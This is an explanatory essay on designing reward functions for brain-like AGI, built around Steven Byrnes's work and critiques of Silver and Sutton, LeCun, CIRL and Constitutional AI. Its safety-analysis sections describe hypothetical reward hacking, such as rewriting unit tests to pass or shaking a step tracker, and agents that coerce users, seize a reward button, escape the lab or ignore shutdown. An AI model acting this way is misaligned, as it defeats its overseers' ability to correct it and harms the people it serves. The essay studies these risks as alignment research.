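# Designing Reward Functions for Brain-Like AGI

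## Brain-like AGI and the role of its reward function

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do the kinds of things people do with their minds, from inventing technologies to running long projects without help. Brain-like AGI would do this with learning and planning methods similar to the human brain's. It would contain a reward function, a fixed and fairly small component that scores what is happening now and so trains the agent's desires. The equivalent component in people makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Reward function design is the study of what a machine's reward function should contain, especially to make the machine care about people.

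Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety as a research fellow at Astera, has written the most on this question. He uses "brain-like" narrowly, for an AGI that would share our methods of learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he rules out several other things the term might suggest, including spiking neural nets (networks that imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells) and whole-brain emulation. A brain-like AGI would not need human drives, and its motives would depend on what its programmers wrote.

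### How a reinforcement learner comes to want things

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number, and changes so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. The reward function is the rule that determines the number. For a board game, it can be a single line of code that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes shows how much that line matters using AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. If the two signs were swapped, the same training would make AlphaZero superhuman at losing Reversi instead of winning it.

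Reward is a poor guide by itself because it tends to arrive late. A chess player gets nothing until the last move. Most reinforcement learners therefore keep a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Suppose an agent in a maze enters a room with food in it for the first time. The value of the room stands at 0, the food gives a reward of 10, and the learning rate, which sets how far one experience can move the estimate, is 0.1. The agent adds to the old value a tenth of the gap between what it got and what it expected:

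0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1

A second visit takes the value to 1.9 and a third to 2.71. It creeps towards 10 and needs 44 visits to pass 9.9. Meanwhile the value spreads backwards. The corridor outside the room gives no reward of its own, but after the first meal it leads to a room worth 1, so the next walk through it lifts the corridor's value from 0 to 0.1. In general the agent applies the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

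where s is the present situation, s′ the one that follows, r the reward, α the learning rate and γ a discount on later rewards (set to 1 in the example). This is temporal-difference learning.

Planning also requires a world model and an actor. The world model predicts what would follow from an action, such as getting wet after jumping in a lake. The actor proposes single actions or whole courses of action. The value function serves as a critic, scoring each proposal by the future the model predicts for it, and the agent carries out a proposal that scores well. The reward function then scores what actually happened, and the update above corrects the critic. This is called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use a variation on it that nobody has invented yet. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 6. Big picture of motivation*, he gives the example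 of getting lunch, where reinforcement learning turns a hunger drive into a desire to go to McDonald's and planning turns that desire into a walk to the bus.

### Plans answer to value

Because the reward comes after the decision, an agent can turn down something its reward function would score very highly. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted. The brain's reward function scores only what happens, so it would rate the drug as good only once he took it. When he thinks about whether to take it, he relies on the learned value of that plan, which is low because of what he knows about addiction.

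A made-up example shows how stable this is. Suppose the plan has a value of −5, the drug gives a reward of 10, and the learning rate is again 0.1. As long as he declines, he gets no reward and the value stays at −5. One dose would raise it to −3.5, and four would raise it just above zero, at which point taking the drug would start to seem like a good idea.

People sometimes go a step further and change how the drug will affect them. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone. Byrnes describes this as an agent editing its own reward function to agree with its value function. This makes sense for the patient, but a programmer who had written an agent's reward function and was relying on it to determine what the agent pursued would not want the agent to edit it.

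A commenter on the post *Human preferences as RL critic values* attributed the refusal of heroin to the actor rather than the critic. He argued that his avoidance is behaviour learned from a lifetime of the critic's evaluations, and that it generalizes in a way that would conflict with those evaluations if he ever tried the drug. If so, isolating only his reward circuitry would miss part of what he values. The disagreement affects which component an engineer should inspect or train, but in both accounts the person decides without consulting the reward function.

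Designers can therefore fail in two ways. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means getting high reward from the reward function as written, but in a way the designer did not want. For example, if a programmer rewards an agent for code that passes its unit tests (small automatic checks), the agent might replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent's learned desires depart from the reward function in situations unlike its training, and Byrnes offers the drug refuser as the clearest case. The next update would usually correct such a departure. He worries about plans for which a correction comes too late, such as one to copy the agent out of the laboratory or to rewrite the reward function.

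### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes maps this machinery onto two parts of the brain. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 3. Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. These parts learn from scratch, meaning their outputs are random and useless early in life and experience then tunes them. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the Steering Subsystem, whose contents are mostly fixed by the genome. He compares those contents to the dull, specific lines of code in tax software that attach one form for Texas and another for a large ledger. For example, one rule produces goosebumps when the body is cold, and another starts rewarding the cortex for finding food when the body is undernourished.

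The Steering Subsystem gets its name from steering the Learning Subsystem, which it does by sending training signals, including reward. Byrnes argues that human and squirrel cortexes run loosely similar learning algorithms but develop different skills, partly because the human brainstem rewards things like social status while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. He calls each component of the reward function an innate drive.

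The division also explains why the brain processes sensory input twice. Mice run from a dark blob that expands overhead, since it often means a bird. The genome cannot wire that reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and it is impossible to predict which neurons will represent dark blobs. So the mouse has a second, hardwired detector in the brainstem. No such detector could exist for debt, popularity or soy sauce. The question of how a fixed reward function could respond to such concepts is known as the symbol grounding problem.

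In Byrnes's picture, a decision begins when the cortex proposes a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym". A large set of predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, estimates which Steering Subsystem signals the thought will lead to, like those for a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps. One predictor, the brain's critic, estimates the thought's valence, or how good it is overall. The Steering Subsystem combines these estimates with its own readings of pain and hunger and sends back a final valence. If the final valence is high, the thought persists and begins to move muscles. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and proposes another, such as going to the café.

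The final valence is usually just the critic's estimate, but the Steering Subsystem can override it. Byrnes cites an experiment in which a salt-deprived animal encounters a cue it has learned is bad, but is immediately attracted to it because it expects a salty taste. The brain therefore separates reward from value less cleanly than the maze agent does, and Byrnes calls valence an odd mixture of the two.

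Byrnes rejects the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 70s, in which a newer mammalian brain sits on top of a lizard brain, although his own model clearly resembles it. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three supposed layers, so in his model both subsystems are ancient and both kept growing. He does credit the growth of the learning subsystem for flexible intelligence. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

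Byrnes's boldest claim is that a hunger striker's wish for freedom, like his wish to eat, goes back to drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, either directly or through learning. The striker may attribute his wish for freedom to reason, but Byrnes traces even compassion and the sense of justice to these drives. He gives several arguments in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026). One is that if MuZero, a planning program related to AlphaZero, gets zero reward in every situation, it will make random moves forever and never begin to pursue a cause. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability as well as aggression. A third is that a cortex that only predicts its inputs learns what is the case, and by Hume's law no statement about what ought to be follows from that.

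Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The MuZero argument shows that a reinforcement learner needs some source of reward, but not where that source is in the brain. Some people reject Hume's law, as Byrnes admits. The rodent findings bear most directly on anatomy, but extrapolating from a mouse's parenting to a person's sense of justice is a big step.

### Whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all

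Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. Replying to a reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes called the idea controversial and attributed much of the disagreement to definitions. The brain does not use the reinforcement learning algorithms found in current AI papers. Textbooks usually assume that reward depends only on the state of the world and the agent's action, whereas a person can feel a reward just from realising that an old remark was a compliment. But the brain clearly does reinforcement learning in the sense psychologists used long before computers, in which animals repeat what turned out well and avoid what hurt, as when a child who has touched a hot stove keeps away from it.

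Byrnes wrote that his friend Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, dislikes the term "reward", and summarised Sennesh's objections without claiming that he endorsed the summary. One objection is that the word suggests something in the environment rather than a signal the brain computes for itself. Another is that it suggests the brain maximizes a sum of future rewards discounted at a fixed rate. This part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology, and Byrnes replied that if anyone published brain-like code, everyone in AI would classify it as reinforcement learning.

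*Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, raises deeper objections. They grant that reinforcement learning has helped to explain brains and build successful machines, but they see "open challenges for RL as a model of animal behaviour in natural environments". Animals aren't given a score as they would be in a game, so the theory must explain how a biological reward function gets its design, and why the same thing is worth more to an animal in one context than in another. Juechems and Summerfield turn to theories in which animals keep track of their current and desired internal states. Byrnes's hunger circuits, which reward food when the body is short of it, work somewhat like this, so the two views may be more similar than their terminology suggests.

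Researchers also disagree about whether the cortex starts out blank. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives a rough estimate that computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would accept most of his account, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would reject it because they think the cortex contains specialised modules from birth. If they are right, part of what makes humans kind may be built into the cortex, and a designer who copied only the reward function would miss it. Programmers who build an actor-critic agent will have to write a reward function either way, but the dispute affects whether the human one is worth copying.

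### The case for studying the brain's training signals

Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, thinks neuroscience has neglected the part of the brain that AI could learn the most from. He says modern AI depends on architectures, learning rules and training signals. In his view, researchers have largely mastered the first two, but the choice of training signal, the loss or reward, "remains deeply underexplored". In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, each training a part of the cortex, and he regards Byrnes's two subsystems as a fuller version of that idea. Byrnes has the same complaint about reinforcement learning textbooks. He estimates that a 300-page textbook covers what the reward should be in a few paragraphs and devotes the rest to maximizing it.

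One of Marblestone's three kinds of evidence is a 2023 report by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what we would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there and left the cortex as a fairly generic learner. This evidence is indirect because the same regions control reflexes and hormones, which could require many cell types even if none of those cells computed reward.

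A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. The reward therefore depends on a comparison inside the bird's brain and on whether it is singing to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many training signals at once.

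Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as far from validated in its details, and expects that testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

### Why ask while language models lead the field

The most capable AI systems today are large language models (LLMs), which first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and only then learn from rewards. Byrnes gave his reasons for working on something else at specific dates, which matter when assessing them.

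*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that LLMs cannot found and run companies as people do, and that the brain is still the only known example of general intelligence. It compares a person, who learns to drive in about a week, with the self-driving car, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers objected that a new driver already has an evolved visual system and a childhood spent around cars, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to people. The comparison therefore does not isolate the learning algorithm, and one reader doubted that reward functions explained much of the gap.

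In January 2026, Byrnes wrote that LLMs were far from being able to take a company from business plan to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. He estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, though he was unsure of both ends of the range. In March he made a more technical argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines training a network like a language model to predict every move another program makes as it learns an Atari game over a million steps, then freezing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. He argues that the frozen network cannot keep improving as the original program did, because that program improved by changing its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) likewise compares current models to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and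 must check his notes.

Commenters pointed to February 2026 work by the company Sakana on auxiliary networks that write new information into a model's weights almost instantly. Byrnes replied that this was not what he meant by real continual learning, which can build whole new fields of knowledge. Another commenter found his definition arbitrary.

Byrnes's July 2026 post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* estimates that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information a model takes in, even where it uses half the computing power. A reader replied that a model's goals and reasoning habits may take up very little information and still be what matters, and Byrnes largely agreed. He was less persuaded by Liu and colleagues (2025), who reported that reinforcement learning let models solve problems that the same models without it failed to solve, no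 matter how many times they tried.

By then LLMs had also produced new results in research mathematics, including on the unit distance conjecture. Byrnes replied that mathematicians could understand such results using concepts they already had. He still holds that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs cannot, "not now and not ever", but concedes that he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. This is a weakness, because an LLM sceptic can reconcile almost any new achievement with the claim after the fact. As Marblestone fairly points out, if large enough LLMs suffice for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

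The case for contingency planning holds even if LLMs keep improving. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver also expect the field to return to agents that learn by reinforcement, and Byrnes observes in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026) that many researchers and companies are trying to build them now. Good behaviour in a chatbot would be little evidence that such an agent would behave well. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he compares that inference to expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. One reader of his 2025 essay argued that LLM developers also face the question of what to reward, since they increasingly rely on reinforcement learning for training.

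### What to write in the reward slot

Byrnes's preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the source code of a future AGI as having a slot for the reward function, which the programmers can fill however they like. They will need to include some things just to make the system work. Byrnes thinks one is curiosity, at least early in training, and another may be a drive to attend to human speech and activity, without which the agent might spend its time finding patterns in clouds.

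Social instincts are not on that list. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social drives yet understand the world and other people well. A company could therefore build a competent AGI without kindness and instead give it a drive to raise the company's bank balance or invent a better solar cell. Byrnes expects something like this by default. A drive to do whatever the supervisor wants would be more attractive, but nobody knows how to write it.

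The design problem is to find reward function code and a training environment that make the agent care whether its programmers and everyone else live or die. Byrnes regards this problem as unsolved. A penalty for lying, for example, would apply only when someone catches the lie, so it would also penalize getting caught, and an agent could avoid it by lying better. Byrnes calls such a reward "behaviorist", meaning that it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world.

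## Rewards taken from measurements of the world and from people's judgements

Most proposals for the reward function take the reward from instruments, or from what people do, say and write down, rather than copying human instincts. The appeal is practical, because nobody has worked out how the brain's social drives operate, whereas heart-rate monitors, exam results and written rules already exist. People can also complain when a machine goes wrong.

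### Grounded rewards

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, the method the maze agent used to update its values. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the abilities of an AI trained on human text and human ratings will reach a limit. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, the agent learns what the expert expects to taste good, and it gets no credit for a recipe that the expert underrates. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward measures the result of following the recipe. They call this a grounded reward, and it can come from a person as long as that person is reporting what happened.

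Silver and Sutton list more than 20 signals from the world that could serve as rewards, including profit, crop yields, exam results and energy consumption. But an agent built to maximize one of these would be hard to direct towards anything else. They therefore suggest making the reward function a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. If a user asked for help with Spanish, the network would reward the agent based on exam results. If the user asked to improve their fitness, the reward would be some function of heart rate, sleep and steps.

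They give no formula for the fitness case, but made-up numbers show how it could work. Suppose the network scores each day by adding three quantities: steps divided by 10,000, hours of sleep divided by 8, and the fall in resting heart rate as a fraction of the user's target. It starts with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The agent considers a hard programme (20,000 steps, 6 hours of sleep, 40% of the target) and a moderate one (10,000 steps, 8 hours, also 40%):

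hard: 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.43

moderate: 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88

The agent recommends the hard programme, and after a week the user reports being exhausted and miserable. Training on that report changes the reward network's weights to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, without the user having to say how much sleep is worth in steps. The hard programme now scores 0.805 and the moderate one still scores 0.88, so the agent recommends the moderate one instead.

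Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels. In symbols, if g₁, g₂ and so on are the measurements and w their weights, the lower level finds the behaviour

π(w) = the policy that maximizes the expected sum of γᵗ [w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …]

and the upper level looks for the w whose π(w) leaves the user most satisfied. A few reports from the user can then direct a great deal of learning that needs no human at all.

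They also present the upper level as a safety measure. In the standard thought experiment, an agent rewarded for making paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. They argue that with an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the weights long before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other when somebody games them, and say that here too "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They add that the physical world would also slow AI down, because even an AI-designed drug needs trials that take time. Speaking on Google DeepMind's podcast, Silver described a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being and which adapted when it detected distress. He did not claim to have the answers and said the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

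### How an agent could game its measurements

*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) agrees with much of the forecast in "The Era of Experience" but objects to the rewards it proposes. An agent scored on heart rate, sleep and steps could get more reward by forcing the user to do endless cardio under threat of death, and by preventing anyone from switching it off. More easily, it could strap the step tracker to a paint shaker. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results could copy itself, steal money, and bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

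Suppose that, in the fitness example, the paint shaker registers 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for 8 hours and gets no fitter. The revised weights give 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 + 0 = 1.7, about twice the score of the honest programme. A designer who noticed could cap the count at 10,000 steps, which would reduce the score to 0.8, below that of the honest programme. After each patch, though, the agent would look for the next best loophole. Here it could add sleeping pills, and 12 hours of sleep would raise the score to 0.1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.15.

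Byrnes expected Silver and Sutton to answer that the upper level solves this. He pictures it as a second, smaller learner inside the reward function, with "good" and "bad" buttons for the user, that chooses weights on perhaps 100 measurements. He admits that the preprint is vague and he may have misread it. But he sees no benefit in a clever way of choosing weights if every choice would make a powerful agent dangerous, and he calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". The user's satisfaction is also a measurement, and an agent could raise it by coercing the user, or by altering them so that they show more signs of happiness.

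A commenter on the post thought feedback would deal with the fitness examples, because while the agent's values were forming, it would be too weak to coerce anyone without being marked down for trying. Byrnes replied with an analogy to AlphaZero, which learns early that losing its queen is bad but can still discover later that a queen sacrifice can win. He expects a capable learner to similarly keep exploring and revise its early habits. But AlphaZero can try queen sacrifices millions of times in self-play, whereas an agent whose first clumsy attempt at coercion led to retraining would have fewer chances. Byrnes's argument therefore holds only if the agent can work out such a plan in its head and get it right the first time, which he expects AGI to be able to do.

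Another possibility is to reward only short-term results. An agent that had to improve someone's fitness within an hour would have little use for a plot to seize power. Byrnes accepts that this might help, and notes that Silver's colleagues at DeepMind were studying a related technique called MONA, meant to stop agents from carrying out long plans that people cannot follow. But the agent would lose the ability to plan far ahead, which Silver and Sutton present as an advantage of learning from experience. Byrnes regretfully agrees with them that AGI will need long-term goals.

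### The reward button

Perhaps specification gaming would also ruin the agent as a product. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that if agents kept producing fake papers and broken code that merely looked good, companies would have to solve the problem before their agents became powerful enough to be dangerous, so safety would develop along with capability.

Byrnes answered that a company could get round the problem with a reward button. The company tells the agent to make $1 billion, and someone presses the button only once the money is in the bank and the company has checked how it got there. The agent does all the work, and nobody needs a formula for good business. He compares this to giving someone a few hits of an addictive drug and then supplying more only if they obey. The method would work until the agent could take the button and defend it.

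The commenter replied that he would be much more optimistic if an agent more capable than a person left the button alone for a year, since companies could then use it to automate alignment research. Byrnes thought the button was unsuited to that research, although it could be used to reward an agent for making money, since a person can check a bank balance. The exchange at least shows how a company could profit from an agent without knowing what the agent would do with more power. Both men also assume that the agent can learn from very rare rewards in a complicated world. Byrnes thinks AGI will require this ability, but nobody has built such an agent yet.

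His examples might suggest that the agent would want the reward signal itself, and another reader argued that it would. On this reader's view, a stupid agent would enjoy videos of the button, a cleverer one would care about the button, and an even cleverer one would notice the wire behind the wall. Byrnes disagreed, because temporal-difference learning attaches value to whatever has tended to come just before the reward. The agent may therefore value real button presses and regard shorting the wire much as people regard an addictive drug. It would then be less eager to tamper with its own circuits, but would still want to get hold of the button just as much.

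### Designing rewards by trial and error

Reinforcement learning already works well in practice despite all this because, as Byrnes explains in his reply to Silver and Sutton, programmers watch what the agent does, and if they dislike it, they change the reward or the training environment and try again. For example, an agent playing the video game Coast Runners collected points by driving its boat in circles while on fire. The designer could add waypoints to the reward so that the boat followed the course. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working and making money until an agent can plan well enough to treat the programmers' corrections as an obstacle and hide what it is doing.

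In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied this way of designing rewards, using a small grid world with food in one place and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the goal was for it to spend as little time hungry as possible. The designer had to choose a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In computational experiments, they found that a reward function could be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it worked well with that algorithm but badly with another. They then watched reinforcement learning experts design rewards for the task and found the same overfitting.

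They also identified a mistake in how the experts reasoned. Experts tended to ask how good each situation was compared with the others and hand out rewards accordingly, but the algorithm maximizes the total over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. The ranking is sensible. Now suppose that ten steps spent fetching food bring four steps of being fed and six of being thirsty, for a total of 4. Ten steps of standing hungry beside the water bring 5, so the agent learns to starve. (These numbers are invented, but the experts' error was of this type.)

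A grid world is a long way from an AGI, but these experts knew exactly what success meant, could rerun the agent as often as they liked, and faced nothing that was trying to deceive them. The overfitting result is also a problem for anyone who plans to perfect a reward function on today's algorithms and then use it with a better algorithm. Silver and Sutton's reward network would automate part of the trial and error, and might avoid the arithmetical mistake by learning from how whole weeks turned out. It would still have to correct its weights whenever the underlying learner improved.

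In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that the reward is arbitrary and depends on the agent: winning for a chess program, nuts for a squirrel, and pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals generally. He would add a component for coming to understand one's environment better. None of these rewards concerns other people. Later he compared the values of future AIs to those that parents try to give their children, and said parents manage this without agreeing on a universal set. This is a reasonable attitude to upbringing, but children are born with social drives that make them responsive to it. Byrnes had asked Silver and Sutton for pseudocode of a reward function that would survive scrutiny, and neither the preprint nor the interview contains any.

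### LeCun's fixed costs and guardrails

Yann LeCun, by contrast, would make the most basic part of the reward impossible to change. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketches an agent that minimizes a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the two parts of this cost. An intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and untrainable, computes the agent's immediate discomfort, such as damage to itself or the violation of a built-in rule. A trainable critic predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. For a state s, the total is

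C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

where the IC terms are intrinsic, the TC terms come from the critic, and another module adjusts the weights u and v to suit the task. The critic learns by looking back. It takes a remembered state and the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and adjusts itself to predict the second from the first.

LeCun's design resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain, with the intrinsic cost in place of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it differs importantly in how it plans. In the standard actor-critic agent, the reward function scores only what has already happened, which is how a person can refuse a drug that his brain would reward. LeCun's agent imagines a sequence of future states and applies the whole cost to them, including the hard-wired part, so a forbidden outcome can count against a plan before the agent tries it. This helps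 prevent the goal misgeneralization that worries Byrnes, where a correction comes only after an irreversible act.

LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could make a robot feel good when it stands up, has a full battery or meets something new, and when it interacts with people or perceives joy in those nearby, which he says would motivate empathy. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that an agent with this architecture could turn out kind, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem in the intrinsic cost module. Code can easily check a battery, but joy in a nearby person is hard to detect because the code receives only the agent's sensory data or the internal states of a world model that learned its own categories. A detector trained on smiling faces would also respond to films, and to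 people whom the agent had drugged or frightened into smiling. On the forum LessWrong, an early reader of LeCun's paper raised the same worry about making human pain a cost.

LeCun has since put more weight on guardrails, under the name "objective-driven AI". The agent would look for actions that complete its task while satisfying built-in constraints, and it would be unable to act in any other way. In August 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion of giving AI something like maternal instincts was a simpler version of his own proposal. He named submission to humans and empathy as two high-level guardrails and added many low-level ones, such as that a robot should not swing its arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compares these to the drives that evolution built into animals.

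The knife rule looks achievable because engineers can measure an arm's speed, detect a person within reach, and test the rule. LeCun usually makes a comparison with jet engines, which became reliable through years of refinement. But submission and empathy are much harder to specify, and these guardrails would matter most in an agent capable of outwitting its makers. An agent that minimizes a cost subject to constraints will also do whatever the constraints permit to lower that cost, whereas a jet engine does not search for ways around its safety features. LeCun is right that a fixed cost prevents drift, but any error in it remains unless engineers can still access the machine. Silver and Sutton's reward network can revise itself, but this gives the agent something to manipulate.

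### Learning the reward by watching people

All of these designs require somebody to decide what to measure. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this by inferring the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. A naive version gives the wrong result, because a robot that watches its owner fetch coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is valuable and start wanting some for itself.

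*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and parameters θ that describe what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and updates it by watching the human. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to make this clear. The paper shows that the human's best strategy in general is to teach, even if they do the task less well as a result. In a navigation task, for instance, someone might take a longer route past several valuable places so that the robot learns about all of them.

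The safety argument depends on the robot's uncertainty. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same researchers consider a robot that can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Let U be the action's true value to the human, with switching off worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, U or 0, and this can never be less than the robot would get by deciding for itself:

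E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. Asking the human first is worth 7, because the human will block the action if it is bad. If the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten, asking is still worth 6.3 − 0.3 = 6. The robot leaves its off switch alone because someone who reaches for it probably knows something the robot doesn't.

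If the robot keeps learning until it is 99% sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 9.8, while asking a person who errs one time in ten is worth only 8.9. The robot will then stop asking, and if the person tries to switch it off, it will attribute this to human error. More generally, an agent that defers because it has more to learn will stop deferring once it has learned enough. This is called the problem of fully updated deference, and it is one of several reservations Byrnes gave in what he labelled a hot take.

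One answer is that people should want a robot to overrule them when it really does know what they want and they are about to make a mistake, because this serves their interests. Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, find that a robot which infers preferences can do better for an imperfect human than one which follows every order. But this holds only when the robot's model can represent the human's true preferences. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructs cases in which a mistake in the programmers' parameterized reward function removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The robot has already become confident of something false by the time it receives the command, so it learns nothing from the command. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original framework, recommends giving the robot initial beliefs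 that rule out no possible preferences. That would help, but nobody knows how to write down such beliefs for an agent that is still inventing its own concepts.

Byrnes's objection about finding the human is more basic, and is a case of the symbol grounding problem. In the mathematics, one player is labelled H, and the robot can see which actions are H's. In a world model learned from scratch, no variables would be labelled as the owner, or as the owner's wishes rather than his habits or reflexes. Byrnes also suspects that algorithms compatible with this approach would be much less powerful than brain-like ones. He is unsure whether learning what a particular person wants at the moment, and then wanting the same thing, would be real progress on the danger from superintelligence. He still thinks a field of reward function design should include the approach.

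There is some evidence against the suspicion about power. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) combined the two-player framework with the type of search used in AlphaZero. Its assistant helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft without being told which of an astronomical number of possible houses they have in mind, and it reduced the number of actions human players needed. The programmers had already specified what a block was and who the player was, so the result does not address the labelling problem.

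*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel and colleagues, makes a related proposal that is useful even to designers who write rewards by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the programmer wanted in the training environment. If that environment contained grass and dirt but no lava, the robot can't infer from the reward what the programmer wants it to do about lava, so a cautious robot will go around it. An agent like this might recognize that a fitness reward written for people who walk is a poor guide to paint shakers. But it would need to know which new features of the situation mattered to the programmer, which is again the problem of concepts without labels.

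### Rewards from written principles

Language models seem to offer a way around that problem, since they were trained on millions of pages about honesty and harm and can apply the words "honesty" and "harm" to new cases. Byrnes complains that programmers must write a reward function in source code rather than English, but developers of language models now do something close to the latter.

*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), introduced the best-known method. A model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against a written principle, and revises it. Anthropic trains the model on the revisions. The trained model then produces pairs of answers, and a language model judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle. Anthropic trains a preference model on these judgements and uses its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. People write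 the principles but do not have to label answers for harmfulness.

Other developers have moved the text closer to the reward. For OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues gave a judge model the company's written safety policies and had it score answers against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, attaches a checklist to each question. A judge marks every item, and the reward can be as simple as the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies:

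r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not. The form is the same as in the fitness example, except that an item can now read "tells the patient when to seek urgent care" and needs no sensor. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which spends much of its length explaining the reasons for the behaviour it asks for. Claude itself uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers.

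Basing rewards on a judge's verdicts is probably the strongest alternative to copying human drives. The reward function can then use concepts such as cruelty without anyone having to find them in the agent's world model, because the judge has its own concepts. People can also debate publicly what the agent should be rewarded for.

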